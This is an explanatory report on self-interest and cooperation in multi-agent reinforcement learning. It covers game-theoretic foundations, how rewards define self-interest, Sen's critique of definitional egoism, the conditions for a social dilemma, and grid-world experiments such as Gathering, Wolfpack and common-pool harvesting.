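# Self-Interest and Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

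## How several agents learn in the same game

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to repeat the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs learn at once in a shared setting. They might control robots in a warehouse, trade in a market or drive cars through a junction. Each program's actions change what the others experience, and one program's reward may rise as another's falls. Much of the research is about whether programs that each pursue only their own reward end up acting in ways that benefit them all, and how to bring that about.

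The field takes its models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists write "player", "strategy" and "payoff" where machine-learning researchers write "agent", "policy" and "reward".

### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to rewards. At each step it observes the state (the current condition of the environment), picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. It picks actions using its policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in every state.

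Rewards arrive over time, and an action that pays at once may cost more later. The agent therefore maximises its return, the sum of its rewards over time with less weight on later ones. The weights come from the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If r(t) is the reward at step t, the return is

r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + γ³·r(3) + …

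With γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 at every step forever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. With γ = 0.5, the same rewards are worth only 6.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two equivalent interpretations of the discount factor γ. It can express how much future rewards count, or 1 − γ can be the probability that the interaction ends after each step, so γ = 0.9 means a 10% chance of ending each time. Either way, γ is part of the goal rather than a setting of the learning method, and changing it can change which behaviour is optimal. In the book's example, a rover on Mars can take a short route, which is equally likely to bring it home or destroy it, or a longer route with small penalties along the way. The long route is best at γ = 0.95 and the short one at γ = 0.5. The discount factor matters for cooperation because cooperating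 often lowers an agent's reward at first and raises it later.

### The Markov game

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. All agents observe the current state s and choose their actions at the same time, forming a joint action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and each agent i receives a reward from its own reward function, Rᵢ(s, a, s′). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the rewards depend only on the current state and joint action.

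Researchers vary the model in small ways. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* that in work on conflicting interests, the agents mostly see only part of the state. Some theoretical treatments, such as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fix the number of steps in advance instead of discounting future rewards.

If πᵢ is the policy of agent i and rᵢ(t) its reward at step t, its expected discounted return is

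Uᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything random, both in the environment and in the agents' choices. Only agent i's own rewards appear inside the brackets, but the policies of all n agents appear on the left. An agent alone in its environment has a policy that is simply best. In a Markov game a policy can only be best against particular policies of the others.

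### A worked example: the prisoner's dilemma

The simplest Markov games have a single state and two agents with two actions each, so a small table describes them completely. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners can each betray the other for a lighter sentence. Each player either cooperates or defects. In each cell below, the first number is the reward of the player who chooses the row, and the second is the reward of the co-player, who chooses the column.

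| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, the row player earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by exactly 1 in both cases, so the row player doesn't need to guess what the co-player will do. Game theorists call such an action dominant. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and raises the co-player's payoff by 3. Other authors use different numbers in the same order (Albrecht and colleagues use −1 for mutual cooperation and −3 for mutual defection), and many more would satisfy the inequalities that make a game a social dilemma.

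Since each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, a solution has to be a set of policies, one per agent. The usual choice is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. We can test whether a set qualifies by holding every policy but one fixed, checking whether the remaining agent could do better, and repeating this for each agent. Mutual cooperation fails the test because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection passes because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Randomising does not help either, since any chance of cooperating lowers the player's expected payoff. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, though repeated rounds allow others.

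John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. An equilibrium may require players to choose their actions at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third.

An equilibrium may not be good for any of the agents in it. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3, but neither player can make that move alone. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement is possible, but it can still leave one player with nothing. For example, the outcome in which one player earns 4 and the other 0 is efficient because every alternative gives the first player less.

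### Learning from one's own rewards

A learning agent usually does not have the table of what the players could earn, so it must find out by acting. The most direct approach is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) describes a strict version in which players cannot observe one another's policies, losses or value estimates, cannot communicate, and have no shared source of randomness.

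A single central program could instead choose every agent's actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (three agents with six actions each have 216). The program must also maximise a single number, so when the agents' rewards differ, someone has to decide how to combine them. Even adding them up determines how much each agent's interests count. Independent learners avoid both problems and can also learn quickly. In a small two-agent foraging task that Albrecht and colleagues ran, independent learners improved faster than a central learner, with 6 actions each to explore instead of 36 joint ones, and both methods reached the best joint behaviour.

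Many independent learners use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and each of the agent's own actions. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

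The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the return that combines the reward just received with the agent's current estimate of what follows. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards this new estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, because otherwise it might never try an action whose value it underestimates.

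Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma over and over. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let the last joint move serve as the state, which gives an agent four states to tell apart. Let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and say that both players have just cooperated. In that state the agent's table holds 20 for cooperating and 18 for defecting. By a random choice it now defects while the co-player cooperates, and it receives 4. In the state that follows ("I defected, the co-player cooperated") its entries are 12 for cooperating and 14 for defecting. The update then runs:

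- fresh estimate: 4 + 0.9 × 14 = 16.6
- difference from the old entry: 16.6 − 18 = −1.4
- new entry for defecting: 18 + 0.1 × (−1.4) = 17.86

The agent has just earned the highest reward in the game, but its estimate for defecting has gone down because the next state has a low estimated value. With γ = 0, its estimates would track only immediate reward, and defecting would have the higher estimate in every state the agent visits often enough.

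Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's policy directly instead of choosing actions from such a table. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, often the weights of a neural network, and the agent shifts them in the direction that raises its expected return. In the classic version, REINFORCE, the agent plays for a while, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action, and makes the action more probable in proportion to that sum. Actor-critic methods replace the sum with a learned estimate, which is less noisy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, if the agent cooperates with probability p and the co-player with probability q, the agent's expected reward is 1 − p + 3q. The slope in p is −1 for any q, so on average each step makes the agent less likely to cooperate. A change in q affects the agent's reward three times as much as an equal change in p, but only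 the co-player controls q. If two such learners start out cooperating nearly always, their expected rewards fall from nearly 3 towards 1, even though each follows its own gradient correctly.

### Why the environment keeps moving

If the co-players' policies stay fixed, an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which the rewards and the probability of each next state are averages over the other agents' actions. Yorulmaz and colleagues write out this "induced" problem in full. Single-agent theory applies to it, so Q-learning, for instance, converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate on a suitable schedule.

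The other agents learn too, so an agent's expected rewards can change even when the rules of the game do not. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability 0.9, so that a single round of cooperating earns the agent 2.7 on average and defecting earns 3.7. If the co-player's own learning lowers that probability to 0.2, the averages fall to 0.6 and 1.6, and the agent's earlier estimates of its rewards are out of date. This is called non-stationarity because, from one agent's point of view, the environment changes as the other agents' policies change.

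In a single round, defecting gives the higher reward whatever the co-player does. Over many rounds, the best policy can depend on the co-player's policy. Against a co-player that starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, steady cooperation returns 30 and steady defection returns 4 + 9 = 13. Against a co-player that always defects, the same two policies return 0 and 10. The co-player may change from one of these policies to the other during training, which would leave the agent with the wrong policy even if it had learned the right one for the earlier co-player.

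A single learner faces a mild form of this problem, since its estimates rest on other estimates that are still changing. With several learners, the usual guarantees no longer hold. Agents can keep adapting to one another in cycles, and Albrecht and colleagues note that the known convergence proofs cover only restricted kinds of game. Part of the difficulty is computational. Yorulmaz and colleagues proved, assuming a standard conjecture about how hard equilibria are to compute, that independent learners in general Markov games cannot always get very close in polynomial time even to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser solution than Nash's. They also found a method that gets that close in somewhat more than polynomial time, so learning independently may take more computation but is not ruled out.

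Independent learning works better in practice than the theory suggests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "both useful and dangerous", and simple independent learners often perform about as well as more elaborate methods. Some researchers even consider non-stationarity helpful. Du and colleagues cite the argument that a growing population of learners can push each agent out of habits it would otherwise settle into.

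### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

How much the agents' interests conflict depends on how their reward functions relate. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. Their interests don't conflict, but they still have to coordinate, and they can't tell from the shared reward alone whose action earned it. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero. When such a game has two players, as in chess and Go, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no Pareto improvement exists and the players can't both gain by cooperating.

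In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the two rewards sum to 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. The players share an interest in a larger total, but each gains by defecting. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) uses the example of two cars at a road junction, each of which can yield or rush. Both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather be the one that rushes. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one car goes and the other waits, so the conflict is over who waits.

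From here on, this report covers mixed-motive games, because only in them can self-interest and cooperation conflict. Game theorists class these games as "non-cooperative", which is a misleading name. Yang and Wang explain that the term means only that each agent maximises its own reward independently and that agents cannot form coalitions to decide together. The agents may well cooperate if doing so increases their own reward.

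## What it means for a learning agent to be self-interested

Calling a learning agent self-interested can mean three things. The first is that the agent is a maximiser, whose choices are consistent enough to maximise some number. The second is that this number is the agent's own reward signal. The third is that the agent is an egoist, whose reward counts only its own material gains, such as the money or points it collects. In multi-agent learning, the term has the second meaning. The designer decides what goes into the reward, and therefore whether a self-interested agent is also an egoist.

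### The designer chooses the reward

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that designers write reward functions to get the behaviour they want. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are tokens that each player collects. If the designer sets an agent's reward equal to its own tokens, the agent is an egoist and defects in a single-round game. The designer could instead set the reward equal to the co-player's tokens. Cooperating then gives the agent a reward of 3 instead of 0 if the co-player cooperates, and 4 instead of 1 if the co-player defects. This agent always cooperates, which maximises its reward but earns it fewer tokens than defecting would.

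*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that any policy with one fixed action per state can be made optimal by a simple reward: +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 when it takes any other. This holds even for a policy of giving every token to a stranger. So we can't infer how an agent treats others from the fact that it maximises its own reward unless we know what that reward is.

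### From consistent preferences to a number

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for describing an agent's aims by a single number. They started from preferences between lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a probability, and required those preferences to satisfy four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

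- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana counts as indifference. Having no view at all breaks the axiom.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads. This holds however the coin is weighted.
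- Continuity: if the agent ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate third, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good to it as a certain banana.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. With a finite set of outcomes, we can build this function by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent likes exactly as much. The outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence then ensures that ranking lotteries by average utility matches the agent's preferences.

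The theorem applies whatever the agent cares about. An agent might want only for its co-player to get many tokens. Of the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, it would then prefer the one that gives the co-player 4 tokens and itself none. If it values each token equally, it is indifferent between mutual cooperation and a gamble that gives the co-player 4 tokens with probability 3/4 and none otherwise. These preferences satisfy every axiom, with the co-player's tokens as the utility, just as an egoist's do with its own tokens as the utility. The theorem derives maximisation from consistent preferences, so selfishness would have to be a separate assumption.

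Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the preferences unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a value such as 4.3 has meaning only through the ordering it helps to express. Yang and Wang note that such rescaling also leaves Nash equilibria unchanged. However, multiplying one agent's rewards by ten may shift the policy that maximises the agents' total reward in that agent's favour, even though its own best policies stay the same. The theorem gives each agent a scale but does not determine how to compare the scales of different agents.

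### From utility to a sum of rewards

Yang and Wang use the theorem to justify the standard reinforcement learning model, in which an agent maximises one expected reward. They refer to a "utility (or, reward) function", equate rationality with satisfying the four axioms, and conclude that we can safely model any intelligent agent as choosing the action with the greatest expected utility. They acknowledge that real decision-makers sometimes violate the axioms, and add that designers can often combine several objectives into one.

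The theorem does not fully support two steps in this argument. First, it shows that an agent acts as a maximiser if its preferences satisfy the axioms, but not that a given intelligent entity has such preferences. Second, the argument moves from utility to reward, but a utility function scores a whole history, while a reinforcement learner receives a number at each step and adds these numbers up.

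Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that this second step is always possible. His "reward hypothesis" is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single-number reward. Bowling and colleagues show that in one sense this follows directly from the four axioms, because the reward for each step can be defined as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. But such a reward may depend on the whole history, and the usual algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience.

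For that, Bowling and colleagues proved, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. Put the same extra step t in front of two different histories. The axiom requires the difference in value between them to shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends on the step and not on the histories. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when their utility has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. This is the discounted return from the previous section, except that the discount may vary from step to step. A single fixed γ is a special case. The rewards are also less flexible than utilities, since we may multiply them all by a positive constant but may not always add one. An extra +1 per step would favour policies that make the interaction last longer.

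Some ordinary social goals fail these conditions. Suppose an agent meets a co-player at junction A and then at junction B, and the designer wants it to yield at exactly one of them, no matter which. The reward depends only on the junction and the action taken there. For yielding only at A to beat yielding at both, going at B must earn more than yielding there. For yielding only at B to beat going at both, yielding at B must earn more than going there. No reward can meet both requirements. Bowling and colleagues trace a counterexample of this form to a violation of the fifth axiom. If the state at B also includes the agent's action at A, a reward for taking turns is easy to write.

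Goals with a guarantee for someone else cause a different problem. An agent might seek as many tokens as possible for itself, provided that the co-player gets at least 1 on average. It then prefers mutual defection, which gives each player 1, to exploiting a cooperator, which gives it 4 and the co-player 0. Mixing each option half and half with mutual cooperation gives the agent 2 and the co-player 2 in the first case, and 3.5 and 1.5 in the second. Both mixtures meet the guarantee, so the agent now prefers the second, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) attributes the problem to the constraint applying to an average, which means that mixing in a safe option can make a forbidden one acceptable. An agent that adds a fixed fraction of the co-player's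 tokens to its own reward avoids this problem, so expected reward can express a trade-off between people more easily than it can express a guarantee.

Some researchers conclude that a single reward number is not enough. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that rewards with several components are useful beyond special cases. Such rewards can express strictly more goals than single numbers can, but Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra goals always violate at least one axiom. Whether that is a fault depends on the goal, since someone who cannot rank justice against mercy is not necessarily confused. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a scalar reward rules out incomparable aims from the start.

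The designer may also be a group of people, and a group can lack consistent preferences even if each member has them. Suppose three people rank three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two of the three prefer answer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle with these proportions to show that pooled preferences may fit no scalar reward. To match the majority preferences, a reward would have to be higher for answer 1 than for 2, higher for 2 than for 3, and higher for 3 than for 1, which is impossible.

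### Sen's objection to economics

Economists had argued about the same slide from maximising to selfishness long before. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, began with Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 made it the first principle of economics that only self-interest moves people. Edgeworth did not think this true of people in general, but thought it close enough in war and trade. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen wanted to know why an assumption that its own author doubted had lasted so well. Part of the answer is historical. Economists were asking whether selfish behaviour could produce a good result for all, so their models had to contain selfish people. The other part is a matter of definition, and the argument goes like this:

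1. A person chooses x when they could have had y. The theorist records a "revealed preference" for x over y.
2. The theorist gives x a higher number than y and calls the number the person's utility.
3. Anyone who chooses consistently therefore maximises their own utility. That includes the egoist, the "raving altruist" and the class-conscious militant.
4. If "utility" also means the person's own interest, everyone who chooses consistently is self-interested, by definition.
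5. People sometimes choose what they expect to leave them worse off, because they think it right. A theory that reads interest off choice cannot represent this.

Sen calls the result "definitional egoism". The word "utility" is first used as a label for choices and then treated as a measure of welfare, without evidence that choices reflect welfare.

The fifth premise rests on a distinction between sympathy and commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you feel ill, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and the action also serves your own welfare. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, you act from commitment. Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is angry when the second takes the large one. The second asks which apple he would have taken. The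 first says the small one, and the second replies that this is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, as a matter of manners or fairness.

A single ranking therefore has to represent too many things: a person's interests, their welfare, their view of what ought to happen and their actual choices. Sen writes that someone with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool".

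Many economists reply that a preference is a person's overall ranking of the options, based on everything they care about, including duties. They never meant it to measure welfare. Someone who keeps a promise that leaves them worse off prefers, overall, to keep it. The theory is still testable because people can choose inconsistently, and Sen accepts that requiring consistency has "surprising cutting power" in the study of demand. On this view, whether people are selfish is a separate question that has to be answered with evidence.

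In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen credits economists such as Gary Becker with broadening what counts as self-interest, but argues that people can have good reason to follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even generous ones. An economist can always add such a rule to a person's preferences. The expanded ranking will fit the person's choices, but it won't show whether they give because others' suffering hurts them or out of duty. People with these different motives may behave differently when the suffering is out of sight.

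*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts revealed preference, which starts from choices, with older theories that start from preferences and judge choices against them. Reinforcement learning usually resembles the older theories, because the designer writes the reward before the agent acts. The claim that an agent maximises its own reward can therefore be false, and after poor training it often is. The claim becomes circular if we instead infer the reward from the finished policy, because a reward of +1 for whatever the policy does and −1 for anything else will always fit. An agent that cooperates only because its training went wrong would then appear to value cooperation.

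*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) extends a criticism of economics to AI, tracing reward maximisation to *Homo economicus*, the model of a person who rationally pursues wealth. It argues that a typical innovator can expect little or no gain, and that many criminals would earn more within the law. These cases are evidence against egoism about money, but not against maximisation in general, since an innovator may value the work itself. Glukhov answers that if we include such motives, nobody can tell what the innovator is maximising. This is a fair worry about people, but a much smaller one about a program whose reward function we can read.

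### Hard cases

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour alone what its reward counts. The table shows the best policy for each of three agents against three fixed co-players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9. The patient egoist's reward is its own tokens. The team agent's reward is the sum of both players' tokens. The fairness agent's reward is its own tokens minus the gap between the two players' tokens.

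| Agent | Co-player always cooperates | Co-player always defects | Co-player copies the agent's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient egoist** | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Team agent** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Fairness agent** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

All three agents behave alike against the copying co-player, which starts by cooperating. The egoist cooperates because this earns it more tokens later, for a return of 30 instead of 13. Against a co-player that always cooperates, the egoist defects, for a return of 40. Patience affects only how the egoist weighs its own future tokens, so it still gives no weight to anyone else's.

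The team agent cooperates even with a constant defector, because the two players then collect 4 tokens between them instead of 2. It gets none of those tokens and its co-player gets all 4, but its reward is the total, so it has done as well as it could. If both players are rewarded with the total, the game becomes fully cooperative, even though the token rules haven't changed. Whether two agents face a dilemma therefore depends on their rewards and can't be determined from the tokens alone.

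If its co-player cooperates, the fairness agent earns 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, because the 4 tokens it gains by defecting are cancelled by the 4-token gap between the players. If its co-player defects, it earns −4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Its reward function must take the co-player's tokens as an input, but the reward is still the agent's own. All three agents are self-interested in the technical sense, although only the first is an egoist.

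A single policy that trains against a copy of itself is harder to classify. As before, an agent's expected reward in a single round is 1 − p + 3q, where p is its own chance of cooperating and q is the co-player's. If the learning rule treats the copy as fixed, only p varies and the policy learns to defect. It also learns to defect if both copies share parameters and the rule sums the updates that would raise each copy's own reward with the other held fixed. But if the rule accounts for the copy changing too, q equals p, the expected reward becomes 1 + 2p, and the policy learns to cooperate.

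Both rules use only the agent's own reward, which in both cases is its own tokens. They differ in whether they hold the co-players' policies constant. Saying that an agent maximises its own reward is therefore incomplete unless we also say whether it treats those policies as fixed. Independent learners treat them as fixed, as does the test for a Nash equilibrium.

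## What makes a situation a social dilemma

Game theorists label the four payoffs of a symmetric two-player game with letters. R is the reward to each player when both cooperate, and P is the punishment when both defect. T is the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. In the running example, R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

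1. R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation is better than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R or P > S, or both: a player has some reason to defect.

The third condition would fail in the running example if T were 7. Two players who took turns defecting would then average 3.5 each per round, more than the 3 they get from always cooperating.

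The fourth condition contains the two motives for defecting. Greed (T > R) means that a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. Fear (P > S) means that a player loses less by defecting if the co-player defects too. Both words describe payoffs, and an agent needs no emotions for them to apply. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, while two other well-known games have one each:

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
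|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. The two cars at a junction face the same kind of choice. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

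In these two games, the better action depends on what the co-player is likely to do. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability q. In Chicken, cooperating earns 1 + 2q on average and defecting earns 4q, so cooperating is better if q is below one half. In Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4q and defecting earns 1 + 2q, so cooperating is better if q is above one half. Convincing a player that the other will cooperate therefore gives the player a reason to cooperate in Stag Hunt but a reason to defect in Chicken.

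### Dilemmas with many players

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo et al., 2018) divides dilemmas with many players into two kinds. In a public-goods dilemma, cooperating means giving something up to provide a resource that everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, also called a common-pool dilemma, an individual gains by depleting a shared resource, and cooperating means holding back.

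Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, describe a public-goods game that works like this in simplified form. Five players have $1 each and can put any part of it into a fund. The fund doubles and the players split it equally, so a player who contributes c ends up with

1 − c + (2/5) · (sum of all contributions)

Suppose five players each start with $1, and each dollar contributed returns $2 to the group, split equally, so the contributor gets back only 40 cents. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $2, and if nobody does, each keeps $1. A player who contributes nothing while the other four contribute everything gets $2.60 instead of $2, and the chance of that gain is the greed motive for not contributing. The fear motive is the risk of being the only contributor and ending up with 40 cents instead of $1.

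*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a common pool with villagers who log a shared forest. Suppose that felling one more tree earns a villager 1 but reduces the value of future timber by 3, a loss shared equally among five villagers. The logger's share of the loss is 0.6, leaving a net gain of 0.4, while the village as a whole loses 2. With only two villagers, the logger's share would be 1.5, more than the 1 earned from the tree. Adding users can therefore create a dilemma even if the forest stays the same.

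A full payoff table for five players would need 32 cells. Hughes and colleagues instead use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which plots a player's average payoff against x, the number of its co-players who cooperate. The curve C(x) shows the payoff for cooperating, and D(x) shows the payoff for defecting. In the public-goods game above, if each player contributes all or nothing, C(x) = 0.4(x + 1) and D(x) = 1 + 0.4x, so a player gets 0.6 more by defecting for every x.

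The conditions for a dilemma also apply to these curves. Each player must receive a higher reward from full cooperation than from full defection or from cooperating alone. Fear is present if D(x) is above C(x) when few others cooperate, and greed is present if D(x) is above C(x) when many do. Hughes and colleagues leave out the condition about taking turns.

### From single moves to whole policies

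Leibo and colleagues argue that most real cooperation takes time and comes in degrees, as when a fishing crew catches somewhat less than it could throughout the season, whereas a payoff table represents cooperating as a single move. People can also see what others are starting to do and react to it, though they know only part of the situation. They have to learn how to cooperate while deciding whether to do so, and one option may be much harder to carry out than the other.

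For such cases, Leibo and colleagues defined the sequential social dilemma. It consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one counted as cooperating and the other as defecting. R is now the expected discounted return to each player when both follow cooperating policies from a given state, and P, S and T are defined similarly. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four returns satisfy the four conditions from at least one state.

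Nobody can work out these returns by hand in a game with thousands of states, so researchers estimate them by empirical game-theoretic analysis:

1. Train agents in several versions of the game, some of which encourage cooperating and others defecting.
2. Choose a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. Policies below one threshold count as cooperating and policies above a higher one count as defecting. Those in between count as neither.
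3. Draw one policy for each player, let them play an episode, and enter their returns in the matching cell of a two-by-two table.
4. Repeat this until the averages settle, then check the four conditions.

The result is an empirical payoff table, which shows what the players would earn if each made a single choice between whole policies.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tried this in 2017 on two small grid-world games. In each game, two independent learners used deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-table with a neural network. In Gathering, the players collect apples worth 1 each, and a picked apple grows back after a delay. Each player can fire a beam, and two hits put the other player out of the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns nothing directly, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

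The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit kept a player out, then counted how often the trained agents fired. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed a rival for a long time. If apples grew back faster than one player could pick them, even patient agents had no reason to attack.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Increasing the extra reward for being together or widening the radius led to more joint captures. Some wolves learned to meet first and then hunt together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before capturing it.

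To build the payoff tables for Gathering, the researchers took cooperating policies from the mild settings and defecting policies from the harsh ones. Most of the settings that met the four conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. The greed came from the chance to remove a rival. The fear arose because two aggressive players each get some time alone with the apples when they knock the other out, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, but some of its settings were Chicken or Stag Hunt.

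The payoff tables of Gathering and Wolfpack can look the same, but giving the agents larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. Defecting is harder in Gathering because the agent has to aim at a moving rival, while a cooperator can mostly ignore the other player. In Wolfpack, an agent can defect by hunting alone, so cooperation is harder because it requires coordinating with a partner. The four payoffs cannot represent this difference in learning difficulty, whatever their values.

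In both games, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more readily. Patience favours whichever behaviour has the delayed reward, which is often cooperation. In Gathering, however, it is attacking, because an attack takes time now and brings its reward later, when the rival is away.

### Depletion, exclusion and territory

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) studied twelve independent learners that collect apples from a common pool. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and an area stripped bare stays bare until the next episode. Each agent also has a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent is directly rewarded or penalized for this.

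Since one agent's return tells us little about the group, the researchers used four measures:

- **Efficiency** is the total reward that all agents collect per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents earn the same, and 1/12 if one of twelve agents earns everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. It is low if they strip the apples early.
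- **Peace** is the average number of agents that are not in a time-out.

An agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably. In a group, the agents were still clumsy for about 900 episodes, and apples stayed plentiful. They soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, every agent earned less than it had at the start of training, when the agents moved at random, and the group collected less than half as many apples.

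After about 1,500 episodes, efficiency and sustainability began to recover, eventually rising slightly above their original levels, while peace fell. The agents had learned that hitting a rival with the beam left more apples for themselves. With several agents always in a time-out, fewer were harvesting, so the apples could grow back. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a version of the same game, describes this as exclusion rather than voluntary restraint. The evidence supports that reading, because the agents learned much less sustainable policies when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam.

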